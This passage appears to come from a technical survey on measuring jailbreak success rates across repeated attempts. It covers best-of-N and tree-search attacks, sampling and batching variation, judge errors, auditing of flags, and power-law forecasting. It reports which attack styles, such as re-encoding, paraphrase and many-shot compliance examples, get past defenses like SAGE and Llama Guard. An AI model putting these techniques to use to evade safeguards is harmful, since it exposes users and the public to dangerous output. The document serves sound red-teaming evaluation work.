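| Source of the choices | A fixed order of options | Random alterations and the target's sampler | A language model that rewrites prompts |
| Test | A condition in the program | A label, harmful or not | A score from 1 to 10 |
| After a failure | Returns to the last choice with untried options | Starts again from the original request | Rewrites the highest-scoring prompts |
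| Meaning of an empty result | No run succeeds, if the search ends | No success in N attempts | No success within the limits of the search |

TAP does not backtrack to discarded prompts either, so it can lose a weak prompt that would have led to a success two steps later.

Withstanding 100 attempts is a much weaker guarantee if the attempts are random alterations, as in best-of-N, than if another model has refined the prompts, as in TAP. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94 percent of requests with about 16 queries each, whereas best-of-N reached 49 percent with 100 attempts. The requests and judges differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap in the number of queries is hard to explain by those differences alone.

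But resampling sometimes reveals more than tree search. TAP succeeded on only 4 percent of requests against Llama 2-7B, while Nguyen and colleagues got harmful responses to half of their requests from the same model just by resampling. Besides the different requests and judges, one likely reason is that Mehrotra and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0 where possible, so they saw only one response to each prompt.

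### What has to vary between runs

The jump from 0.6 to 78 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet combines the effects of repetition, changed wording and random sampling. Hughes and colleagues separated these effects by sending the original wording 500 times and running the attack at temperature 0 as well as 1. The table shows their results for written requests.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
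| Original wording, 500 attempts | Almost no gain from repetition, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 19% on GPT-4o, 7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Altered wording | After 10,000 attempts, 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1, depending on the model | After 500 attempts, about 66% on GPT-4o, 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The percentages for the original wording are the attack's results divided by the improvements the paper reports. The paper's text appears to swap two models. It lists GPT-4o at 56 percent with a 22-fold improvement and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 68 percent with a 3.5-fold improvement. But the paper's table of results by number of attempts lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 57 percent and GPT-4o at 66 percent, so the 22-fold improvement belongs to Claude.

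On these models, changing the wording mattered more than the randomness of the sampler, but it matters less on a model that already fails often. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 100 times each at temperature 1. The original wording got harmful answers to 52 requests, and random character changes raised this to 89. A tester who runs both versions can see how many failures come from repetition alone and how many more an attacker can get by altering the text.

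Hughes and colleagues also tested whether successful prompts keep working. They sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. On average, text prompts produced a harmful answer only 30 percent of the time, image prompts 25 percent and audio prompts 15 percent. For text, the rate ranged from 15 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never.

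These repeat rates help show where the successes come from. For example, attempts on two requests, A and B, could both succeed 1 percent of the time on average. On request A, every alteration works 1 percent of the time. On request B, one alteration in 100 always works and the others never do.

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 100 alterations, 1 response each | 63% | 63% |
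| Success with 10 alterations, 10 responses each | 63% | 10% |
| Success with 1 alteration, 100 responses | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that a successful prompt works again | 1% | 100% |

The real repeat rates fall between these extremes. Even 15 percent is far above the chance per attempt on a request that took hundreds of attempts to break, so some alterations must be much more effective than others. But most prompts that succeed once fail when they are sent again, so the randomness in sampling matters too. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system and does not discover wordings that work reliably.

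Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula that keeps the two sources of variation apart. If a tester tries N alterations of one request and draws M responses to each, and alteration a works with probability pₐ, then

ASR@(N, M) = 1 − [average over alterations of (1 − pₐ)ᴹ]ᴺ.

The ASR for a whole test is the average of this quantity over the requests. When M = 1, the formula reduces to the usual one, where p is the average of the pₐ. When M is larger, the result also depends on how much the pₐ vary, as it does for request B. A report of "1,000 attempts" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether these were 1,000 alterations with one response each or, for example, 10 alterations with 100 responses each.

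Because a jailbreak prompt may never produce the same response again, testers should record the response as the witness, along with the exact prompt, model version and settings. A developer who resends a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal has learned very little. If a prompt works 30 percent of the time, a single retry fails 70 percent of the time, but ten retries all fail only about 3 percent of the time.

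### Why temperature 0 does not remove variation

Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a hosted model fully repeatable, because rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

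A language model performs billions of such additions for each token. To save time, servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch's size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on whether it runs alone or in a batch.

Willison (2025) quotes an article by the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes variation in outputs to the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. Many people used to blame processors finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but the article rejects this as the main explanation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation can be fully deterministic for a given batch. The user still sees variation because nobody controls which other requests end up in the same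 batch.

Engineers can prevent this variation by writing code whose order of addition does not depend on the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab did this and got identical output in 1,000 runs of an open-weight model. The basic version of its code cut the server's token throughput by about 61.5 percent. Outside testers can't install such code on a commercial service, so they should expect some variation at temperature 0.

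That variation can't replace sampling, because it affects only near-ties between tokens and gives no information about responses that the model would give 5 percent of the time at temperature 1. Hughes and colleagues noticed it in their tests at temperature 0 and judged that it contributed little compared with the alterations.

### When repeats are not separate attempts

Zhang and colleagues found that 100 responses in their own experiment amounted to one attempt, repeated. One of their attacks used a fixed template, so it sent the same prompt every time. They had also set the target's temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, so only batching could make the responses differ. Each response did come from the model, so reading them would not have revealed the error. The researchers changed the temperature to 1 and reran the entire experiment.

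An error like this makes a model look safer than it is. If a request has a 1 percent chance of failure per attempt, 100 independent attempts produce at least one failure 63 percent of the time. A hundred copies of one attempt produce a failure only 1 percent of the time, but the report would still list N = 100.

To detect the problem, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by N, and reporting the median over all requests. In their corrected experiment, the median was between 0.97 and 1. A value near 0 can mean that the attempts were mostly copies or that a filter blocked the prompts and returned the same refusal each time, so they treat a low value as a warning to investigate. A high value is weaker evidence, since two responses can differ by one word and still come from effectively the same attempt.

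The safeguards around a model can also add variation. SAGE, a published defense, adds an instruction telling the model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering it. The model samples this assessment along with its answer, so each new attempt also gets a new assessment. In one test of Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, at least one of 100 attempts succeeded for 59 of 100 requests at temperature 1, but for only 16 at temperature 0. Without SAGE, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the number only from 96 to 83. Someone who tested the defended system at temperature 0 and then deployed it at temperature 1 would greatly overestimate its protection.

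### What random alteration misses

Attacks that work well against one generation of models may work poorly against the next. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Claude Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the response was harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, counting each complete tree search on a request as one attempt.

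| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The models blocked fixed disguises almost completely. Franco tried six of them on every request, and they succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if each success had been on a different request, they would have affected only 1 percent of the list. Two adaptive attacks, TAP and an older one that refines a single prompt in a loop, produced 1,000 of the 1,315 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 570 of the 620 against Fable 5.

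Learning from refusals explains only part of this. Just over half of the recorded tree-search successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, before the attacker had seen any of the target's answers. On Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewording did almost as well as a full tree search. In both attacks, a language model rewrites the request to give it a more acceptable context, which random spelling changes cannot do.

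The ranking of the models is less certain. In the two attacks used on all three models, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7 and 10.1 percent. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of its higher figures. All the rates are probably too low, because the five judges reviewed only responses that an earlier automatic check had flagged, but the tests also left out filters and monitoring that a deployed product might have.

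In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacking model held five conversations with each target and succeeded in two with Claude Opus 4.6, one with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and one with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the four successes came with the opening message. Five conversations per target are far too few for a comparison, since two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. The study is more useful for showing which attempts to count. Three attacks on Gemini never took place because the attacking model refused to write them, and a tester should leave such cases out of N.

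Franco sent each disguised request only once and did not test best-of-N jailbreaking, so the low success rates for fixed disguises do not show that it would fail on these models. If every request had the same 0.17 percent chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts at each would succeed at least once for 82 percent of them. If the successes came from a few requests that the models were unusually likely to answer, most of the others might never succeed. Only a test with repeated attempts on each request can distinguish these cases.

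Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show more directly what a test limited to random character changes would miss. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, with no defense, with SAGE, and with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests. The "fixed re-encoding" in the table restates the request in a different form, using the same form every time. Each figure is the number of requests, out of 100, that produced at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts.

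| What the attacker sends | No defense | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original wording | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| A fixed re-encoding | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Re-encoded paraphrases | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Random character changes broke only 3 of 100 requests behind SAGE, which would look almost perfect if that were the only attack tested. The fixed re-encoding broke 67 with the same number of attempts. Against Llama Guard 3, the re-encoding broke few requests and paraphrasing broke many. Without a defense, random changes broke 89 and the re-encoding broke 95, so a test of the bare model would not have revealed the large gap between them behind SAGE. The severity of the answers also matters, since only 24 of the 67 requests broken behind SAGE led to an answer with specific, usable details. All of these results come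 from a single small model, and the numbers could be quite different on larger ones.

Random alteration also works better when combined with other methods. Hughes and colleagues placed a long series of examples of harmful compliance before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples alone succeeded on only 6 percent of requests. Combined with random alterations, they succeeded on 89 percent in 6,000 attempts, compared with 74 percent for random alterations alone. The combination also needed about 28 times fewer attempts to reach 74 percent.

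A best-of-N test that finds no harmful answers puts an upper bound on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, only for the kinds of alteration it used. The same request may have a much higher p when someone rewrites it. An evaluator who wants to represent a capable attacker should therefore include rewording by a person or another model, adaptive search, and combinations of methods, and state the number of attempts for each.

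## Judging responses when one hit decides the result

A repeated-sampling test counts a request as broken as soon as the judge flags one response as harmful, so a single wrong label among thousands can change the result. Suppose a model is perfectly safe and the judge wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 acceptable responses. With one attempt per request, the measured ASR would be about 0.1 percent, close to the true value of zero. With the same judge and 1,000 attempts per request, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, so the measured ASR would be about 63 percent.

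### How the judge's errors enter the formula

The false-positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable responses that the judge flags. The false-negative rate, m, is the share of harmful responses that it misses. On any one attempt, the judge can flag a harmful response correctly, with probability p(1 − m), or flag an acceptable one by mistake, with probability (1 − p)f. The chance of a flag is therefore

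q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f,

and if the attempts and the judge's errors are independent,

observed ASR@N = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

The table shows the results of this formula for 1,000 attempts and a judge that misses 20 percent of harmful responses. The third column is for a judge with no false positives, and the last two are for a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| p | True ASR@1,000 | Observed, misses only | Observed, misses and false flags | Share of flags that are genuine |
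|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 63.2% | 55.1% | 83.5% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 63.2% | 0% |

Missing 20 percent of harmful responses has nearly the same effect as cutting the test from 1,000 attempts to 800. This hardly matters for a request with p = 1 percent, because 800 attempts are still far more than an attacker needs. For a rare failure, ASR@N is almost proportional to the number of attempts, so the measured value is about a fifth too low. False flags also distort the results most when failures are rare. Once p falls well below f, the observed ASR depends almost entirely on the judge.

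An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the first equation for p:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

This correction works poorly for rare failures. If the judge flags 0.11 percent of responses and f is 0.1 percent, p is about 0.013 percent, but if f is 0.11 percent, p is zero. Few validation studies are large enough to distinguish these two values of f.

The formula also assumes the same error rates for every response to a request. If a judge never recognizes harmful answers written as fiction, for example, more attempts with a prompt that always produces fiction will not reveal the failure.

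### Judges that disagree

Some of the disagreement between judges comes from different definitions of harm. Nguyen and colleagues applied several judges to the responses from their experiment, in which they sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8.

| Judge | What counts as success | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The response contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
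| Classifier trained on human preferences | Its risk score exceeds 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria | The response is specific and convincing | 50% |
| Informal manual review | A researcher's subjective judgment | About 42% |

StrongREJECT is a published method for scoring jailbreak attempts. It scores a refusal as zero. For any other response, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings minus 2, divided by 8. A response rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, above the researchers' threshold of 0.5.

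The 100 percent for keyword matching means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 50 percent from the Qwen3 judge is more believable because the manual review largely agreed with the cases Qwen3 flagged, but the researchers did not formally validate this judge.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of eight attacks on three models. One attack translates requests into languages less common in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It ranked first under keyword matching, with 96.0 percent, and last under the StrongREJECT criteria, with 2.7 percent. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest. An attack that uses fictional scenarios scored zero with the classifier but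 37.3 percent under the StrongREJECT criteria.

Even with the same judge, changing the number of attempts reversed another ranking. An attack that rewrites requests beat the fictional scenarios by 64 percent to 32 percent when the researchers ran five searches for it and sampled one response for each scenario. It lost by 16 percent to 66 percent when they ran one search and sampled five responses.

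Judges also make mistakes when the definition is fixed. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge had false-positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent. At 3.9 percent, a judge would wrongly flag at least one response in a set of 100 acceptable ones 98 percent of the time. A judge can have high overall accuracy and still raise many false flags. On the second set, which contained no refusals, one judge classified 85.5 percent of responses correctly, but 35 percent of its flags were wrong.

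### What people find when they read the flags

A judge's error rate on a small test set may not hold in a long attack, where most responses are refusals or garbled text. Biroli checked the output of an actual attack on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The attack used 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 requests and drew one response to each version, for a total of 4 million responses. Two judges, Granite Guardian (a general safety model) and the classifier released with HarmBench, labeled all of them. Human labelers then assessed 500 responses in a blind audit, counting a response as harmful if it gave even part of the requested content. The table leaves out 37 responses they were unsure about.

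| Verdict of the two judges | Responses | Harmful in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 (88%) |
| Only HarmBench flagged it | 6,118 | 61 of 84 (73%) |
| Only Granite flagged it, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 (2%) |
| Only Granite flagged it, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 (12%) |
| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 (3%) |

When each group is weighted by its size, only 14 percent of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those HarmBench flagged. But Granite caught 85 percent of the harmful responses that at least one of the two judges flagged, while HarmBench caught 30 percent.

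These figures imply that HarmBench wrongly flagged about 0.06 percent of all responses. That rate is low for a single response, but over 10,000 attempts it produces about six false flags per request on average. Granite's rate was about 3.7 percent, or more than 370 false flags per request. After 10,000 attempts, Granite had flagged at least one response for each of the 400 requests, and HarmBench had done so for 395. For 361 requests, both judges had flagged the same response at least once.

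The 3 percent in the last row of the table, applied to 3.8 million responses, gives over 110,000 missed harmful responses, several times the estimated 29,000 among all the flagged ones. The 3 percent figure is very uncertain because it rests on three responses, but even at 1 percent, the low end of Biroli's interval, the judges would have missed about 38,000. An audit limited to flagged responses would not have found any of these.

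A larger study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged, from five attacks on four open-weight models. Only 1,437 of them (22 percent) were harmful, even though the labelers counted partial compliance and instructions that would not work as harmful. The paper's text gives 22 percent as the share of harmless responses, but its counts show that this is the share of harmful ones.

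Four other judges then did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. They might do better on ordinary output, which includes the obvious refusals that the first judge had already removed. But the flagged responses determine the ASR, so accuracy on obvious refusals does little to make the ASR reliable.

In one of the study's comparisons, best-of-N's ASR fell from the highest of all the attacks to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of the judge's flags that were genuine. This correction is crude, because a request with many flags is more likely to have at least one that is genuine. If each flag has a 22 percent chance of being genuine, independently of the others, then at least one is genuine 71 percent of the time with five flags and 92 percent with ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses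 per request.

More flags help less when the judge keeps making the same mistake. In Biroli's experiment, Granite flagged every request at least 90 times. On the 20 hardest requests, almost all the flags that HarmBench did not share were false. Adding a second judge does not fully solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still wrong. In Biroli's audit, requiring both judges to agree raised the share of genuine flags to 88 percent, but kept only about 15 percent of the harmful responses that at least one of them had caught.

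### The limit on searching with an imperfect judge

The same problem affects any search that stops when an imperfect test accepts a result. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied it in programming, where a model writes solutions until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass because the tests do not cover every case. Their formula for the chance that the tests reject a program is equivalent to 1 − q above, with a correct program in place of a harmful response.

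For a single task, the share of accepted results that are genuine is p(1 − m)/q, which does not depend on N. More attempts raise the chance of finding something the tests accept without making an accepted result more likely to be correct. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. A test with no false positives, such as a proof checker, does not impose this limit.

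When tasks vary in difficulty, results accepted later in the search are also less trustworthy. In a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues divided tasks into easy ones, which Llama solves on 87 percent of attempts, and hard ones, which it solves on 13 percent. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The formula gives a 96 percent chance that an accepted program is correct on an easy task, but only 37 percent on a hard one. The search finishes most easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mainly from hard tasks. In a jailbreak test, a first flag after 5,000 attempts therefore deserves more suspicion than one after five.

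This limit applies to a search that accepts the first passing result. An evaluator can do better by having a person read the flagged responses and continuing the search whenever a flag is false.

### Manual review and false plateaus

When manually reviewing flagged responses, Hughes and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the response gave the user information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. They also added filters to prevent false flags from ending a run. Many false flags were responses that only restated the request, so a response had to differ from it by more than eight words. It also had to be longer than 50 words and could not contain certain phrases suggesting that the model was trying to decode a hidden message. Such filters can also discard real jailbreaks, since a harmful answer may be short.

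Some false flags stopped runs early. Suppose a run stops at attempt 400 and a reviewer later finds the flagged response harmless. The reviewer changes the result to a failed attack, but nobody made attempts 401 to 10,000. The request then counts as unbroken at every number of attempts up to 10,000, although another 200 attempts might have broken it.

Several corrections of this kind flatten the curve of ASR against N, which makes the attack seem to have reached its limit. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to these corrections and suggest resuming the interrupted runs. Unless those runs are resumed, reviewing the flags removes false successes but leaves the ASR too low at large N.

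### An auditing procedure

1. Define harm before sampling. The definition should specify whether success means any answer other than a refusal, some relevant information, or instructions that would work. It may need to vary with the type of request, because an insult is harmful in itself, while instructions for a weapon may need to be correct to be useful. Labelers should agree on borderline examples before they see the results.

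2. Validate the judge on responses from the same model and attack, including ones that the search has selected. The labelers should not know the judge's verdict or which attack produced a response. The sample also has to be large enough for the planned number of attempts. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes no mistakes on 500 acceptable responses 61 percent of the time, so a perfect score on 500 does not justify using it unchecked for 1,000 attempts per request.

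3. Audit every flag if possible. To calculate ASR@N, a reader can go through the flags for each request in order and stop at the first harmful response, since one is enough. If 14 percent of the flags are genuine, this takes about seven readings on average. If every flag is false, the evaluator should continue the run until it finds a genuine failure or uses up the attempt budget. When there are too many flags to read, the evaluator should audit a random share, with a separate sample for the hardest requests.

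4. Audit a random sample of the responses that the judge passed, including some for requests that appear unbroken. Even a few harmful responses in this sample can imply a large number in the whole test.

5. Report ASR@N under at least two judges, along with the result of the human audit. If one judge guided the attack, another should produce the final labels. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B for both jobs in two of their attacks, and one of these, which rewords requests persuasively, scored 52.7 percent with that judge but only 6.7 percent with the classifier. A gap like this may come from different definitions of harm or from errors by either judge, so the evaluator should keep all the responses for others to label again.

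## Estimating success at larger numbers of attempts

An evaluator who has drawn 100 responses to each request can use them to estimate the attack success rate at 10 attempts. The rate at 10,000 attempts depends mostly on requests on which no attempt has succeeded yet, so estimating it requires an assumption about how often further attempts on those requests would succeed.

### Using the runs already recorded

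Suppose that the judge has flagged k of the n responses drawn to one request. For any N no larger than n, the estimator for pass@k also works for ASR@N, with a harmful response counted as a success:

estimated ASR@N = 1 − C(n − k, N) / C(n, N).

The fraction is the share of all possible picks of N responses that contain no harmful one. With n = 100 responses, of which k = 2 are harmful, a pick of N = 10 misses both harmful ones only if they are among the 90 left out. This happens with probability (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) = 80.9 percent, so the estimate is 19.1 percent. The plug-in method, which puts the measured rate of 2 percent into the formula for independent attempts, gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3 percent.

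The first estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. Each pick of N responses is a set of N independent attempts, so it has exactly a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of containing no harmful response. The plug-in estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)ᴺ flattens as p grows. Underestimating p by some amount therefore raises the estimated chance of no harmful response by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

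The bias is larger when n is small. With p = 10 percent, the true ASR@10 is 65 percent. If each test has only ten runs, 35 percent of tests find no harmful response, and both methods estimate zero. In every other case the unbiased method gives 100 percent, because the only way to pick ten responses is to take all of them. Its average is therefore 65 percent, which equals the true value. The plug-in method gives 65 percent after one hit and 89 percent after two, but its average is only 49 percent. The unbiased method is useless for a single request here, since it can only give zero or 100 percent, but it works well when averaged over a long list of requests.

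Stopping at the first success biases this estimate upward, just as it biases estimates of p. A tester who stops on attempt n gets an estimate of N/n, capped at 100 percent. When p is 10 percent and N is 5, that estimate averages 67 percent, but the true value is 41 percent. Hughes and colleagues drew their curves by resampling from records that end at the first success, so their figures for small N may be somewhat too high.

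As Feng and colleagues point out, the formula also requires n to be at least N. An evaluator with 100 runs per request can't use it to estimate ASR@1,000.

### Why each request needs its own estimate

Suppose a list has two requests, one with p = 10 percent and one with p = 0.01 percent. One hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed on the first request but have only a 1 percent chance of succeeding on the second, so the average ASR@100 is about 50 percent. About 5 percent of all responses are harmful, and an evaluator who used that figure as p for both requests would wrongly predict an ASR@100 of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99 percent.

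| Attempts | Prediction if both have p = 5% | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 82% |

Under the pooled estimate, about 90 attempts would bring ASR@N to 99 percent, but the real figure is nearly 40,000. Pooling overestimates ASR@N whenever N is more than 1 and the requests differ in difficulty, because extra attempts on an easy request can't make up for a hard one that is still unbroken.

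Real requests differ in difficulty, and to some extent the same ones are hard for different models. Hughes and colleagues ranked 159 requests by the number of attempts needed to break them. For most pairs of models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical order. The correlations between the model with circuit breaking and the others were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defense protects against a different set of requests. Because difficulty varies, an evaluator should record n and k for every request, estimate ASR@N for each, and then average the estimates.

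### How exponential curves add up to a power law

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. But when Hughes and colleagues plotted results for whole lists of requests, they found something close to a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts has the same proportional effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true.

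The simplest case is a long list on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The average share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1 / (N + 1).

The table compares this list with one on which every request has p = 50 percent. Both lists have the same ASR after one attempt.

| Attempts | Unbroken if every p is 50% | Unbroken if p is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
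| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Practically none | 1% |
| 999 | Practically none | 0.1% |

After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mainly those with p below about 1/N. These become rarer as N grows, but some always remain. On the evenly spread list, one request in a hundred has p below 1 percent and one in a thousand has p below 0.1 percent, so each tenfold increase in attempts leaves a tenth as many requests unbroken.

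Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, with constant C, then for large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C Γ(b) N⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When ASR is close to 100 percent, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests unbroken. A small b means many very hard requests and slow progress. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve the share unbroken. Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a true power law requires this particular pattern of hard requests.

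Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against the jailbreak records of Hughes and colleagues and records of small models attempting 128 mathematics problems. Individual requests and problems followed exponential curves, and most averages followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose ASR rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of very hard requests, since the attack succeeded on every request within its budget. However, Hughes and colleagues report a final ASR of 94 percent after manual review for what appears to be the same model, so this explanation may depend on how false flags are treated.

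Forecasting is difficult because the requests with the smallest p determine the result at large N, but a test with n runs can't measure any p much below 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution whose share of requests below 1/n matches the observed share. On artificial data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the success curve. It still assumes a shape for the distribution below 1/n, because many distributions can have the same share there but divide it differently.

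### Fitting a line to the success curve

Hughes and colleagues made no explicit assumption about p. They fitted the formula

−log(ASR@N) = a N⁻ᵇ

directly to the average results. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into a straight line with slope −b. The researchers averaged 100 resampled curves, chose values of N evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale so that large N would not dominate, and ignored the first five points.

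An evaluator can make a rough version of this forecast from two measurements. Under the formula, −log(ASR) falls by the same factor from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts as it does from 100 to 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 41 percent at 100 attempts and 63 percent at 1,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.892 to 0.462. Dividing 0.462 by the same factor gives 0.239, which corresponds to an ASR of 79 percent at 10,000 attempts. The measured value was 78 percent.

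The next table repeats this calculation for the three models whose results appeared earlier. It also gives the results if the unbroken share, 1 − ASR, falls by a constant factor instead.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | Forecast from −log(ASR) | Forecast from 1 − ASR | Measured ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 79% | 77% | 78% |
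| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 52% | 45% | 50% |

The two formulas nearly agree when the ASR is already high but differ by seven percentage points for Gemini. Both describe the same power law at large N, but they have not yet converged at an ASR of 30 percent.

In the full experiment, Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts for text at 10,000 attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. At 7,200 attempts, the errors were 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The average error over all models and types of input was 4.6 points. The models were the 2024 systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described earlier, plus several open ones.

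Forecasts were accurate for models that ended with a low ASR, but consistently too low for models that ended with a high one. For some models, including GPT-4o, the measured curve also bent slightly away from the line, toward greater success. Underestimating ASR is dangerous in a safety forecast because it makes a model look safer than it is, and later researchers found the same tendency.

### Assuming a distribution for p

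Feng and colleagues model the differences between requests explicitly. Their method, SABER, assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average p is α / (α + β). Near zero the density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α plays the role of the exponent b in the power law. The method has three steps:

1. Draw n responses to each request and count the hits.
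2. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable.
3. Extrapolate from the measured ASR@n with the formula

   ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n/N)^α.

Suppose that 100 attempts break 75 percent of requests and that α is 0.37, the value Feng and colleagues fitted for random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini. With 1,000 attempts, the share of requests left unbroken should fall from 25 percent to 25 × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7 percent, so the predicted ASR@1,000 is 89 percent.

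They tested the method with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, for twelve combinations. In each combination, they drew 10,000 responses to each of 159 requests to get a reliable value for ASR@1,000. They then tried to predict that value from a random 100 of the responses. The average error was 1.66 points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its abstract and results support 1.66.) The largest error was about six points, and most of the remaining errors were underestimates.

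A baseline that put each request's measured rate into the formula for independent attempts was off by 12.04 points on average. It fails because it treats a request with no hits in 100 runs as unbreakable. SABER treats the same result as evidence that p is small and uses the other requests to estimate how small. The formula above also did better than a fitted line like that of Hughes and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues tried on the same data.

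The fitted distributions help explain why attacks can change rank as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a model trained to write additions to the prompt, had α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which means most requests are either easy or extremely hard for it. Random alterations had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which means fewer requests are extremely hard. The fitted averages imply that ADV-LLM succeeds on 27 percent of single attempts and random alterations on 15 percent. With 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM broke 75 percent of requests and random alterations 93 percent.

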